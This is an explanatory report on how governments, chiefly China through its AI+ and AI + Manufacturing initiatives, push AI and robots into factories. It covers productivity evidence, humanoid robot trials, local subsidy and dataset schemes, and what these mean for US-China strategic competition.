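# State-directed AI in manufacturing and its effect on strategic competition

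## What does it mean for a government to steer AI into factories?

State-directed AI in manufacturing is a form of industrial policy. A government uses targets, public money, state-owned firms and its own purchasing to spread artificial intelligence and robots through the country's factories faster than the factories would adopt them on their own. China's programme, which now includes the AI + Manufacturing initiative that eight government bodies published in January 2026, is the one other governments watch most closely. *Embodied AI*, a report by Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) for the German institute MERICS, calls it "the world's boldest experiment in AI diffusion". Chinese officials hope the programme will keep output growing as the workforce shrinks. Officials in Washington and elsewhere worry that greater manufacturing capacity may let a country make more weapons, and that using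 AI widely in factories may help it develop better AI.

### Basic terms

AI diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use across a country's firms, as distinct from the invention of better AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding said in a podcast for ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the potential users of a general-purpose technology such as AI are essentially every sector of the economy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a plant in Guangdong where high-definition cameras on a 5G network feed images to an AI system that helps with quality inspection. The plant's equipment repair rate fell by 20 percent, and the plant saves a little over 1 million renminbi ($140,000) a year. It would take thousands of plants with similar savings to have a noticeable effect on a national economy.

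Factory programmes aim at diffusion within a country, but policy papers also use "diffusion" for the international spread of chips and models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight AI releases, describes American policy in this second sense. The US "AI Diffusion Rule" regulated chip exports, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for selling allies the full stack of American AI technology. China promotes its models abroad too. One kind of diffusion can happen without the other. For example, Chinese models could be popular with programmers worldwide while Chinese foundries still inspect castings by eye.

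A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models existing at a given time. A production engineer might use one through its developer's online service to write the control program for a new packaging line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model as one whose weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, anyone can download. A maker of car seats could download such a model, train it further on photographs of its own faulty stitching, and run it on a computer beside the line. The photographs would stay in the building, and a foreign supplier could not switch the model off.

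The usual definition of an industrial robot comes from the standards body ISO. *Industrial robots*, a guide from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), gives it as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes. IEEE's *Industrial robots* explains that reprogrammability distinguishes robots from older automation. A welding arm that engineers can reset in software for next year's car body is a robot, but a machine that can only move one part from one station to the next is not. The definition does not require AI. Chang and colleagues report that most robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines that do a single job, such as sorting or assembly. These robots could do other jobs, but the factories have no reason to reprogram them.

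Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. Many such systems use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and returns motor commands. The Chinese company UBTech is testing humanoid robots in electric-car plants, where they sort materials and assemble simple components. Its founder says humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as humans. *China's Embodied AI*, a report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a broad Chinese effort to reach general AI through machines that learn from their surroundings, whereas many Western laboratories expect to reach it through language models.

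Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) calls it multifactor productivity. Economists find its growth by subtraction:

growth of TFP = growth of output − *a* × growth of capital − (1 − *a*) × growth of hours worked

Here *a* is the share of income that goes to capital. If a pump factory with a capital share of 40 percent buys robots that raise its capital by 20 percent, cuts hours by 5 percent and makes 10 percent more pumps, its TFP grows by about 10 − 8 + 3 = 5 percent. Output per hour grows by about 15 percent, but two thirds of that gain comes from buying more machinery. A subsidy can therefore raise output per worker substantially while raising efficiency much less.

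A dual-use good or technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine tool that cuts gearbox housings for lorries can also cut them for armoured vehicles. Surge capacity is the ability to raise weapons output quickly in a crisis or war. As Loidolt (2025) explains in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, the US Army publishes two production rates for missile plants: what the line can make with one eight-hour shift five days a week, and the most it can make with its present facilities. The gap between the two is the simplest measure of surge capacity. Loidolt, a researcher at the US National Defense University, uses "surge" only for a temporary rise that does not mobilise the civilian economy. That definition excludes a car plant that switches to making drones, which may be the most important case for a country with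 many robots in its civilian factories.

### What the state adds

Factories buy robots even without government direction, for reasons that IFR says include better parts, faster cycles, less scrap, safer work and lower costs. Rising wages strengthen the cost motive. The Chinese broker Guotai Securities, cited by Chang and colleagues, calculates that a humanoid robot becomes commercially viable at 160,000 yuan, because a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and a factory wants its money back within two years. Humanoids in China cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. At the low end of that range, annual wages would have to reach 150,000 yuan for a factory to recover the price in two years, assuming the robot is as good as the worker it replaces.

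A government that does not want to wait for wages to rise can pay part of the price of automation. Some Chinese provinces and cities cover up to 30 percent of the cost of automation projects. A 30 percent discount would bring the 300,000-yuan robot down to 210,000 yuan, which is still too expensive, so a state that wants humanoids on production lines this year needs more than a modest subsidy.

The government also sets targets. The Chinese cabinet's "AI+" policy of 2025 calls for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent a few years later. Planners also want to double robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, by 2030. Inspectors can check a robot count, but *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the US research firm Rhodium Group, describes the AI+ percentages as vague and difficult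 to quantify, which leaves local officials free to decide what counts.

Public money also reaches the firms that make the machines. In China, a national venture fund and three regional ones have 1 trillion yuan to invest over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. State ownership gives a government more direct control, because it can tell the managers it appoints at a steelworks to automate whether or not doing so is profitable. Governments can also buy the machines. A public training centre that orders several hundred humanoid robots gives their maker sales before private factories want them. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, 80 percent of the contest for government support takes place at the local level.

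State policy and market forces influence the same factories at the same time. Chang and colleagues name four drivers of China's robot expansion: a labour shortage, rising labour costs, state policy, and a manufacturing base strong in cars and electronics, where robots are easy to place. The number of installed robots doesn't show how much each driver contributed, so judging a programme requires an estimate of how many robots factories would have bought without it.

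### American and Chinese emphases

Factory programmes attract more attention abroad because the United States and China are making different bets on AI. American hopes for growth rest heavily on frontier models, and investors have funded them accordingly. Luong cites Bloomberg estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI capital expenditure in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies, though Bank of America put the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion. Chinese planners put more weight on deployment. They expect cheap models adapted to particular industries to bring returns sooner than frontier models. China also has far more machines to connect those models to, with about 2.03 million factory robots in 2024 against 394,000 in the United States, according to CSIS.

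The difference is one of emphasis. Chinese laboratories are still in the frontier race, and the founder of Zhipu AI, a leading one, told employees in July that the company still aims at artificial general intelligence. China's emphasis on deployment also does not mean that it leads in deployment. CSIS compares three surveys. In one, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI in 2024, against 65 percent of American ones. In another, from 2025, Greater China and North America were nearly level at 56 and 57 percent. Microsoft counted people instead of organisations and found that 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese used AI, against 26.3 percent of Americans. None of the three measures AI use in factories, and most of the two million robots contain no AI. China clearly leads in factory robots, but it has not been shown to lead in AI diffusion.

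Analysts disagree about whether China chose this course. Since October 2022, US export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods or know-how to certain countries or buyers, have cut Chinese firms off from the most advanced AI chips. Rhodium Group attributes China's focus on deployment to its constraints, "due in large part to US export controls". Luong calls the matter an open question. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers copied public code repositories for language models around the dates of major US policy announcements. Weekly copies per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. This fits the idea that US policy pushed China in this direction, but it is a correlation and concerns programmers, not factory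 managers.

China seems to have chosen the goal of putting AI into factories before the chip controls of 2022. Its 2017 national AI plan already called for AI in manufacturing, and Jin and colleagues found that both governments were promoting open-source AI before the controls. But the controls seem to have encouraged China's heavy reliance on cheap open-weight models that run on modest hardware. Looser chip controls might therefore draw Chinese money back towards frontier training, but they would give planners no reason to drop a goal they already held.

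### From programme to rivalry: four links

Factory policy matters to strategic competition only if four claims hold: the government's programme raises AI adoption, adoption raises output, that output can be put to military use, and all this alters the AI race. Any of the first three could be true while the next is false. The fourth could also hold without the third, because a factory can supply data for better AI without ever making a weapon.

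Programmes can pay for capacity that nobody uses and so fail to raise adoption. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered cloud companies up to 50 percent off their power bills to attract data centres, but Luong notes that data centres in these regions ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Similarly, a factory could buy a robot to get a grant and leave it idle, and the robot would still appear in the robot count.

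Even when factories use the new equipment, output may not rise, or may take years to do so. The OECD describes a J-curve in which measured productivity can stall or even fall while firms retrain staff, reorganise work and fit new systems to old ones, with the gains becoming visible only later. Evaluators who measure results during the dip would judge a sound programme a failure. Defenders of a bad programme can also blame its poor results on the dip, and this is hard to refute at the time.

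The step with the least capacity limits the output of a whole production line, and in military production that may be a step that civilian factories cannot supply. When the US Army ordered new Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in May 2022, it had not bought any for 18 years. Some parts of the seeker head were no longer on sale and needed redesign, most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired, and solid rocket motors were in short supply. Loidolt reports that the Pentagon and the manufacturer expected no deliveries before mid-2026. More robots in American car plants would not have solved any of these problems. This is an American example, and Chinese arms makers may have maintained their production lines better.

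The claim about the AI race depends on data. In Luong's account, a model used in a factory generates operating data, the data improve the model, and the better model goes into more factories, all without the most advanced chips. This loop affects competition between states only if the data reach the people who build models. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), wrote in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were still "fragmented and scattered", and called this a leading bottleneck for Chinese models. If each factory keeps its own photographs of defects, for example, no developer has the training set that the argument requires.

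## How do robots and AI change what a factory can produce?

A new machine raises a factory's output only if it adds capacity at the slowest step, called the bottleneck. Suppose a plant makes cordless drills at five stations. Moulding can handle 120 drills an hour, motor winding 100, assembly 40, testing 90 and packing 110. Every drill has to pass through assembly, so the plant makes 40 an hour. A second winding machine would double that station's capacity to 200, but the plant would still make 40 drills an hour, and wound motors would pile up in front of assembly. Doubling assembly's capacity instead would raise output to 80. Doubling it again, to 160, would raise output only to 90, because testing would then be the slowest station.

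The second winding machine might still save money. If both machines run without an operator, the plant makes its 40 drills with fewer workers, and output per worker rises. That helps a country short of labour, since the workers the plant no longer needs can take other jobs, but it doesn't give the country any more drills.

Besides speeding up a bottleneck, a plant can get more out of it by reducing breakdowns, faulty parts and setup time. If assembly breaks down for a tenth of the shift, the plant averages 36 drills an hour instead of 40. If a tenth of the motors that reach assembly are faulty, four of every 40 drills are scrap. If the crew spends one hour of an eight-hour shift setting up for a different model, the day's output falls from 320 to 280.

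### What each technology does

Fixed automation, such as a press that stamps the same bracket all year, speeds up production, makes quality more consistent and reduces labour, but it is hard to adapt. A bottling plant that changes its bottle may have to rebuild the machine, so fixed automation is worthwhile mainly for products that sell in large numbers for years.

A programmable robot gives up some speed for flexibility. Engineers can load a new program overnight, although they often need new grippers and fixtures too. Robots also keep an even pace around the clock, which can matter more than arm speed. If the drill plant works one eight-hour shift, a robot no faster than the assemblers could run day and night and raise daily output from 320 drills to 720, the most that testing can handle in a shift.

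In machine vision, a camera photographs each part and a model trained on pictures of sound and faulty ones marks the defects. This improves quality directly. It also raises output if the camera checks parts before assembly, because a faulty motor caught there does not use up one of the 40 slots an hour, as a faulty drill caught at the end would have. Training the model is a large fixed cost that a plant spreads over many units, according to McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a study based on US Census Bureau surveys. The technology therefore suits high volumes of similar items. *Inside China's factories, computing power is reshaping manufacturing* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that a vision system at a soy sauce factory in Foshan can identify more than 13,000 soybeans a second. A workshop that makes one-off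 parts rarely has enough pictures to train a model.

AI scheduling assigns each order a machine and a time, and revises the plan when a delivery is late or a machine stops. It raises output without making any machine faster, by keeping the bottleneck supplied and grouping similar jobs. If the drill plant changes models four times a day at 15 minutes each, and a better plan needs only two changes, assembly gains half an hour, enough to make 20 more drills. The benefit is mostly flexibility, so a factory with one product gains little from it.

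Predictive maintenance reduces breakdowns. Sensors record a machine's vibration, temperature and electric current, and a model looks for patterns that preceded past failures. Mechanics can then replace a worn bearing during planned downtime, before it fails and stops production. The extra running hours raise output if the machine is the bottleneck, but on a winding machine with spare capacity, predictive maintenance mostly saves repair costs.

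AI process control adjusts a process while it runs, for example by changing the temperature and pressure of a moulding machine. Better settings reduce scrap and often shorten cycles. McElheran and colleagues describe a system that starts with settings that work fairly well and searches for better ones by trying others. It loses some production at first but improves quickly as volume grows. Plants that make one product in large quantities benefit most, because changing products restarts part of the search.

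Software agents work on the paperwork around production. Xinhua's *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom* (2026) reports that the industrial AI company Black Lake Technologies showed more than ten agents for quotes, engineering, scheduling and order tracking at a Shanghai industry fair in October 2026. The agents share information about each order, so a change at one stage can alter the plans at later ones. They reduce office labour and customers' waiting time. If a mould shop takes five days to quote and ten to cut the mould, one-day quotes shorten delivery from 15 days to 11, but the shop still can't cut more moulds in a month.

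Embodied AI is an attempt to make robots more flexible. An ordinary robot needs each part in a known position, so factories build trays and feeders to hold it there. A robot that can see the part and work out how to grip it doesn't need much of that equipment. It is usually slower than a dedicated machine, so it is best used for work that people still do by hand because fixtures were never worth the money. It mainly replaces labour there, but it can also raise output if the hand work is the bottleneck, as it is in the drill plant.

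### What companies report

At the same fair, the robot maker JAKA showed a wheeled humanoid that picks items out of tightly packed bins. Li Zhipeng, JAKA's head of solutions, told Xinhua that at a car-headlight factory the time per bin had fallen from 105 seconds to 28, and the time to deploy the system on a new job from 12 months to 57 days. The 105 seconds seem to be the robot's own time before engineers tuned it on site, so the drop reflects how much JAKA improved its robot, and a worker who needs 25 seconds would still be faster. The shorter set-up may be the bigger advance, because a factory that changes products every year has no use for a robot that takes a year to prepare.

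Since 2025, the electronics company TCL has used a robot with 3D vision to plug connectors into television sets in Huizhou. Lei Dengsi, a senior engineer there, says the robot has helped TCL reach a pass rate of 99.8 percent, but gives no earlier rate. Faulty sets would have fallen from ten in a thousand to two if the earlier rate was 99 percent, but only from three to two if it was 99.7 percent. In the second case, the robot's main contribution would have been to save labour.

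One Chinese case does include a human baseline. According to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a robot called the G2 taps holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker took about 18. At that pace, the robot would make about 40 percent more parts an hour. But this compares the robot's best time with the worker's typical time, and Xinhua does not name a source for either.

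AGIBOT reports that its G2 robot loads tablets into test stations at the contract manufacturer Longcheer. The trade site IIoT World lists the company's figures as 310 tablets an hour, a success rate above 99.9 percent and 36 hours to fit the robot into the line. At the stated 19 to 20 seconds per operation, one robot moving one tablet at a time would load only about 185 an hour, so the 310 must involve more than one robot or more than one tablet per operation. The success rate is more impressive, since at 310 tablets an hour it implies at most about one failure every three hours.

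Cloth is harder to handle than tablets. Aitu, which makes sewing robots, told Xinhua that its machines separate pieces of fabric correctly 97 percent of the time, for one product and one type of fabric. Somebody has to stay nearby to deal with the failures. Aitu still expects a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months.

All these figures describe one station, and a faster seat-belt station raises a plant's output only if tapping holes was the slowest step. Nearly all the figures come from firms that sell the robots or have invested in them, and such firms have little reason to publish trials that went badly.

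Data also make it difficult to expand from one station to a whole company. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Are Humanoid Robots about to take over carmaking?*, Andreas Kühne, who oversees more than 100 AI projects at the carmaker Audi, says that prototypes are mostly easy and data are the hard part. Unless every line records its data in the same way, engineers have to build a translator for each system. Audi therefore wants, for example, the paint shops at all its plants to commit to a project before it goes into production.

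### What happens to whole factories

Most independent evidence on whole factories comes from outside China, and some of the most detailed is from McElheran and colleagues. They helped the Census Bureau write questions on AI for a compulsory 2021 survey of plant managers, which gave them data on about 28,500 plants. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and then to 2021. They define AI as systems that learn and predict, such as machine vision or maintenance software, and their data predate the spread of generative AI. About 23 percent of plants used any AI in 2021. Managers most often named cost as the main barrier to using it.

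In 2021, plants one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity, after adjustment for size, equipment, other software and management. Among firms followed over time, AI adoption between 2012 and 2017 was associated with a productivity loss of about 2 percent. But firms that had used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, by about 0.8 percent in employment and 0.3 percent in output per worker over the whole period.

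This fits the J-curve that the OECD describes, but the rise was small. By a rough comparison, the average adopter had recovered about a fifth of its earlier loss by 2021. This is probably an overestimate, because the growth figures leave out firms that closed before then.

A different method in the study gives a much larger fall in TFP, 44 percent. Plants that choose AI differ from plants that don't, so the authors looked for something that makes a plant more likely to use AI without otherwise affecting its productivity. They used whether managers named lack of AI expertise as a barrier to adoption. Plants whose managers didn't name it used slightly more AI, by 0.08 of a standard deviation, and were about 6 percent less productive per worker. The method attributes that whole gap to the small difference in AI use, then multiplies it by about twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard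 deviation.

The effect of any other cause of the gap would also be multiplied by twelve, and a shortage of money is a plausible one. The shares of managers naming each barrier add up to almost exactly 100 percent, which suggests that each manager named only one. The plants with "no lack of expertise" would then include the 43 percent whose main problem was cost, and a plant short of money may be unproductive for reasons other than AI use. But the authors also checked workshops making custom orders and firms with a single plant, two groups in which answers about expertise did not predict AI use. The productivity gap nearly disappeared in both, as their method requires.

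The estimated 44 percent loss of productivity, even if correct, applies only to the roughly 3 percent of plants that adopt AI only because they happen to have the expertise, so a typical factory should not expect a loss that large. These marginal plants were much less likely than average to keep digital records. They matter for public policy because a subsidy works by persuading factories that would not have bought the technology on their own. A government that pays reluctant factories to install AI may therefore be steering it to those where the early losses are worst.

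The dip occurred partly because plants that took up AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. At plants more than 25 years old, managers also dropped habits such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff, and the authors attribute about half of the loss at old plants to this. By the study's estimates, the early effect on productivity is positive for firms younger than about 13 years and negative for older ones. Plants that continuously produced a few products had a smaller dip, which is consistent with the reasoning about volume above.

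McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that other studies disagree about the short-term effect. Today's AI is far more capable than the systems managers described in 2021, and better tools could make the dip shallower, but they would not remove the cost of reorganising a plant around them.

### What humanoid robots do in factories in late 2026

Most humanoid robots don't work in factories. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of the year. About 2,900 of these robots, or 13 percent, went to manufacturing, while Chinese factories already had some two million conventional robots. Entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60 percent. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), citing Counterpoint's latest count, reports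 that shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter and that the growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public venues.

Factories' share of humanoid deployments is growing from a low base. IDC (2026), another research firm, found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85 percent of deployments in 2025. UBTech, which sells mainly to car and electronics makers, has since raised its 2026 shipment forecast for its industrial humanoid from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Chinese authorities have also launched a programme that aims to create the capacity to deploy humanoids and similar robots on a scale of 10,000 by the end of the year. Because this official target is for capacity, the number of robots in use may be lower.

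The best-documented trial of humanoid robots is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that robots from the American company Figure handled 90,000 components there over ten months, helping to build more than 30,000 cars. The Miami Herald, citing Figure, reports that they worked ten-hour shifts five days a week and met BMW's targets for accuracy and speed. Over about 2,150 working hours, the robots together averaged about 42 parts an hour. *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026) reports that BMW brought in Figure's next model in June 2026 to put parts in the order the assembly line needs them. *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the company began a pilot of humanoid robots in Leipzig the same month, in battery assembly and component production.

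Toyota's Canadian plant signed a commercial agreement for only seven humanoid robots after a year's trial with three, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*. The robots unload containers from automated tugs and work apart from people. Larger deployments are still only planned. Tesla has started to produce its Optimus humanoid in California, and Elon Musk said customer shipments could be ready in 2027, according to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed.

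Reliability falls sharply when a robot leaves the job it has practised. Figure reports that its humanoids completed 56 percent of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, up from 9 percent for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). No production line could use a machine that fails almost half the time. The 99.9 percent that AGIBOT reports comes from one fixed movement with one kind of product. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, expects companies to spend until 2028 proving robots in single processes, and coordinated work across several tasks to spread between 2028 and 2030.

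Mike Wilson, chief automation officer at Britain's Manufacturing Technology Centre, sees hands and safety as the two obstacles to using humanoid robots in factories. Humanoids still lack grippers as capable as human hands, which keeps them out of jobs such as fitting trim inside a car. A two-legged robot also falls over when someone presses the emergency stop, whereas an ordinary robot halts. Because humanoids in factories are about the size and weight of a person, plants tend to keep them away from staff. Wilson thinks a company building a new factory would do better to design it around simpler industrial robots. Humanoids make more sense in existing plants, where a human-sized machine can take over unloading and carrying without a costly rebuild.

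## Which governments are doing this, and with what tools?

China has planned the modernisation of its factories for more than a decade, and each plan has carried over part of the one before. Made in China 2025 (MIC2025), which the Chinese cabinet published in 2015, covered ten manufacturing sectors, including robots and machine tools, ships, aircraft and electric vehicles. Its best-known target was for Chinese firms to supply 40 percent of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025.

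In December 2021, fifteen Chinese government bodies issued a five-year plan for robotics that focused more on the factories buying the machines. It aimed to double the number of robots per manufacturing worker by 2025 and to increase the robot industry's revenue by at least 20 percent a year. Factories could meet the first goal with imported Japanese robots, but the second depended on Chinese robot makers selling more.

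China's cabinet issued the AI+ Initiative in August 2025, a month after the White House published its AI Action Plan. The initiative moved the emphasis from machines to the use of AI and set a target of 70 percent penetration by 2027, which Rhodium Group found hard to quantify. According to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in the US policy journal *American Affairs*, the Chinese text mentions neither competition nor the United States.

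China's AI + Manufacturing initiative applies the country's AI+ policy to factories. Eight government bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), published it in January 2026 as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Its first appendix opens with the first line of Made in China 2025, which calls manufacturing the foundation of a powerful country. The same week, MIIT released a separate plan to upgrade industrial networks at 50,000 firms by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026).

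In March 2026 China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and commits the government to carry out AI+ in full. American Affairs counts more than fifty mentions of AI in it, nearly five times as many as in the 2021 plan. Takayuki Ito, president of the International Federation of Robotics, says in the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) that thousands of regional and sectoral plans must now align with the national plan. In October the chief engineer of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told reporters that the ministry was drafting policies for "next-generation smart manufacturing" (China Daily, *China mulls policies to accelerate smart manufacturing*, 2026).

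### The 2027 targets and who pays for them

China's AI + Manufacturing initiative aims to put three to five general-purpose large models into deep use in manufacturing by 2027. It also targets 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical uses of AI that other factories can copy, and 1,000 benchmark firms to serve as examples. China has roughly half a million industrial firms above the official size threshold, so the benchmark firms would be about 0.2 percent of them. None of the five targets measures output, cost or productivity. Officials could meet all of them while most factories carried on as before, although the planners clearly hope other firms will imitate the examples.

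The initiative has no budget of its own. It directs officials to use existing funding channels and the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). American Affairs reports that provinces usually have to commit their own money to get a share of such national capital. The initiative also encourages local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which refund part of a firm's spending on rented computing power or AI models. Much of the cost therefore falls on provinces and cities.

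Shanghai, for example, subsidizes AI through vouchers. The city sets aside 600 million yuan for computing power, 300 million for models and 100 million for data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). It refunds up to 30 percent of compute rent, 50 percent of a model contract and 30 percent of a data purchase. A valve maker that spent 2 million yuan on compute, 1 million on a model and 1 million on data could recover 1.4 million yuan, or 35 percent of the total. The city and district together may cover all the compute rent for up to a year, with preference for young and small firms, according to China Electronics News (2025). That would double the valve maker's refund to 2.8 million yuan.

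The funds are small compared with Shanghai's goal of having 3,000 manufacturers adopt AI within three years. At the basic rates, firms like this one would exhaust the data money after about 330 claims and the compute money after 1,000, and AI developers can claim from the same funds. In July 2026 the city added up to 40 million yuan for renting compute to develop and apply industrial models, but only up to 5 million for using somebody else's model (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing*, 2026). The highest cap therefore helps firms that build models or run them on a large scale more than it helps an ordinary factory.

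Cities also compete by offering larger subsidies. American Affairs reports that local compute vouchers typically cover 30 to 60 percent of costs, and that Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million in a single voucher, several times the usual amount. Larger subsidies can raise adoption if they reach firms that could not otherwise afford AI. But if Hangzhou only attracts a company that would have rented the same computing power in Shanghai, China spends more public money without increasing AI use.

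Besides vouchers, the initiative relies on pilot bases, where firms can test a production method on a small scale before paying for a full line. Jiangsu province is building two national pilot bases, in Nanjing and Suzhou. The initiative also calls for humanoid robot training grounds and model production lines, with priority for humanoids in typical factory jobs.

The cabinet or the Communist Party appoints the leaders of China's central state-owned enterprises, which are supposed to adopt AI first and open their plants to large-scale trials. Shanghai uses its own state firms in the same way. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025) encourages state-owned manufacturers to lead by example, and the body that supervises the city's state firms co-signed it.

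The initiative's stated aims do not include defence. Its sector guidance covers large aircraft, spacecraft, drones and shipbuilding. For shipbuilding, it calls for automated cutting, welding and spraying. Some firms in these industries also make weapons, so the stated aims do not rule out military benefits.

### From the ministry to the factory

The central government is pursuing its target of 100 datasets through provincial and city governments. After publishing the initiative, MIIT issued a notice asking provinces to run dataset pilots. Jiangsu's industry department then sent the industry bureau of each city in the province its own notice, *关于组织开展江苏省工业和信息化领域行业高质量数据集建设先行先试工作的通知*. The cities look for groups of at least two members, such as a machine-tool maker and a software company, led by an organisation registered in Jiangsu. By June 2027 the groups are to collect machine readings, work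 orders, manuals and other records from their industry and turn them into datasets that can train models.

The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026) calls for around 100 high-quality industry datasets by 2027, the same number as the national target. It also calls for about 100 industrial agents and at least 100 benchmarks of AI use, each a tenth of the national figure.

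Shanghai requires firms seeking funding as model "AI + manufacturing" enterprises to build at least five datasets, five models or agents and five valuable uses of AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *2026年上海市制造业智能化发展项目申报指南* (2026). The city has chosen ten firms for its first round, from industries including shipbuilding, steel, aerospace and nuclear equipment, according to Qiao's *培育活跃生态 上海推动“AI+制造”规模化发展* (2026).

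Jiangsu and Shanghai alone could thus report about 150 datasets. Either the national target is very easy to meet, or the ministry will count only datasets of a higher standard than the localities do. Shanghai's guide accepts a dataset that covers a single use, which could be one plant's photographs of bad welds and might help only that plant. The city's July 2026 measures are stricter on this point. They support data projects by groups of manufacturers and AI companies only if other firms in the industry can use the results.

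Policy ideas also pass from local governments to the national government. Shanghai issued its plan on 11 August 2025, ten days before the date on the cabinet's AI+ document and almost five months before the AI + Manufacturing initiative. Shanghai was already offering compute and model vouchers when the initiative recommended them, although the national planning agency had encouraged compute vouchers in 2023. American Affairs describes a regular pattern in which one locality tests a policy and others copy it. The national targets therefore partly add up what ambitious cities were already doing, so Beijing is not responsible for all the activity that followed them.

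### What local officials gain from good numbers

According to American Affairs, provincial and city officials advance by delivering visible achievements in Beijing's priority sectors before their terms end. A dataset or a certified factory is visible within a year or two, but a gain in productivity may take longer, especially if measured productivity dips first. Responsibility is also easy to trace. Wuxi City (2025), one of Jiangsu's industrial centres, names the bureau in charge of each task in its manufacturing plan for 2025 to 2027 and sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for its national pilot work.

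Smart factories are the most developed example. Six Chinese national bodies run a scheme with four grades: basic, advanced, excellence and leading. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于开展2025年度上海市先进级智能工厂申报工作的通知* (2025) sets out how the city applies it. A firm first rates its own digital maturity on a public website, and its district then decides whether to nominate it. Each district may nominate up to ten factories, or twelve if it already has at least 30 rated advanced or above.

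In the upper grades, an excellence-grade factory must use AI in at least 20 percent of its production and management "scenarios", and a leading one in at least 60 percent. The official list has 40 scenarios, including scheduling, fault prediction and energy management. But the scheme does not specify how much AI a scenario needs, so a factory that uses a chatbot to draft repair instructions and one that uses a model to run its furnaces could both count a scenario toward the threshold.

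Jiangsu's 2026 plan aims for about 5,000 advanced-grade factories that use AI in more than 20 percent of scenarios, although the national rules set no AI minimum for that grade. It also aims for about 100 excellence-grade factories that use AI in more than 50 percent. The province had 1,808 advanced-grade factories in January, according to inJiangsu's *Jiangsu enhances digitalization of manufacturing industry* (2026). To get close to 5,000 by 2027, officials need many more firms to apply, and they have made it easy to start. Under a scoring guide, the Jiangsu government's *江苏省智能工厂梯度建设典型场景企业自评价参考* (2026), a firm that gives itself 70 points out of 100 is a candidate for advanced grade, and one with 80 is a candidate for excellence grade. The province's website then automatically suggests a grade based on the firm's answers.

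Some provinces tie funding to the number of firms that upgrade. The Jiangxi Department of Industry and Information Technology's *关于支持深化制造业数智化转型的若干措施* (2026) describes a "horse race" in which the province pays its cities according to how many firms reach level 7 of its digital scale or climb higher. A city gets nothing from this fund when a factory installs a useful system without changing level. Jiangxi also pays 2 million yuan to every firm it names a provincial benchmark, so the firm and its city government both gain from the same favourable assessment.

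The results also matter for a province's standing in Beijing. In *江苏深化“1650”产业体系建设 以集群筑峰壮大新兴产业动能* (China Electronics News, 2025), written for the ministry's annual work conference, Jiangsu's industry department reported two new leading-grade and 43 new excellence-grade factories in 2025 and said no province had gained more.

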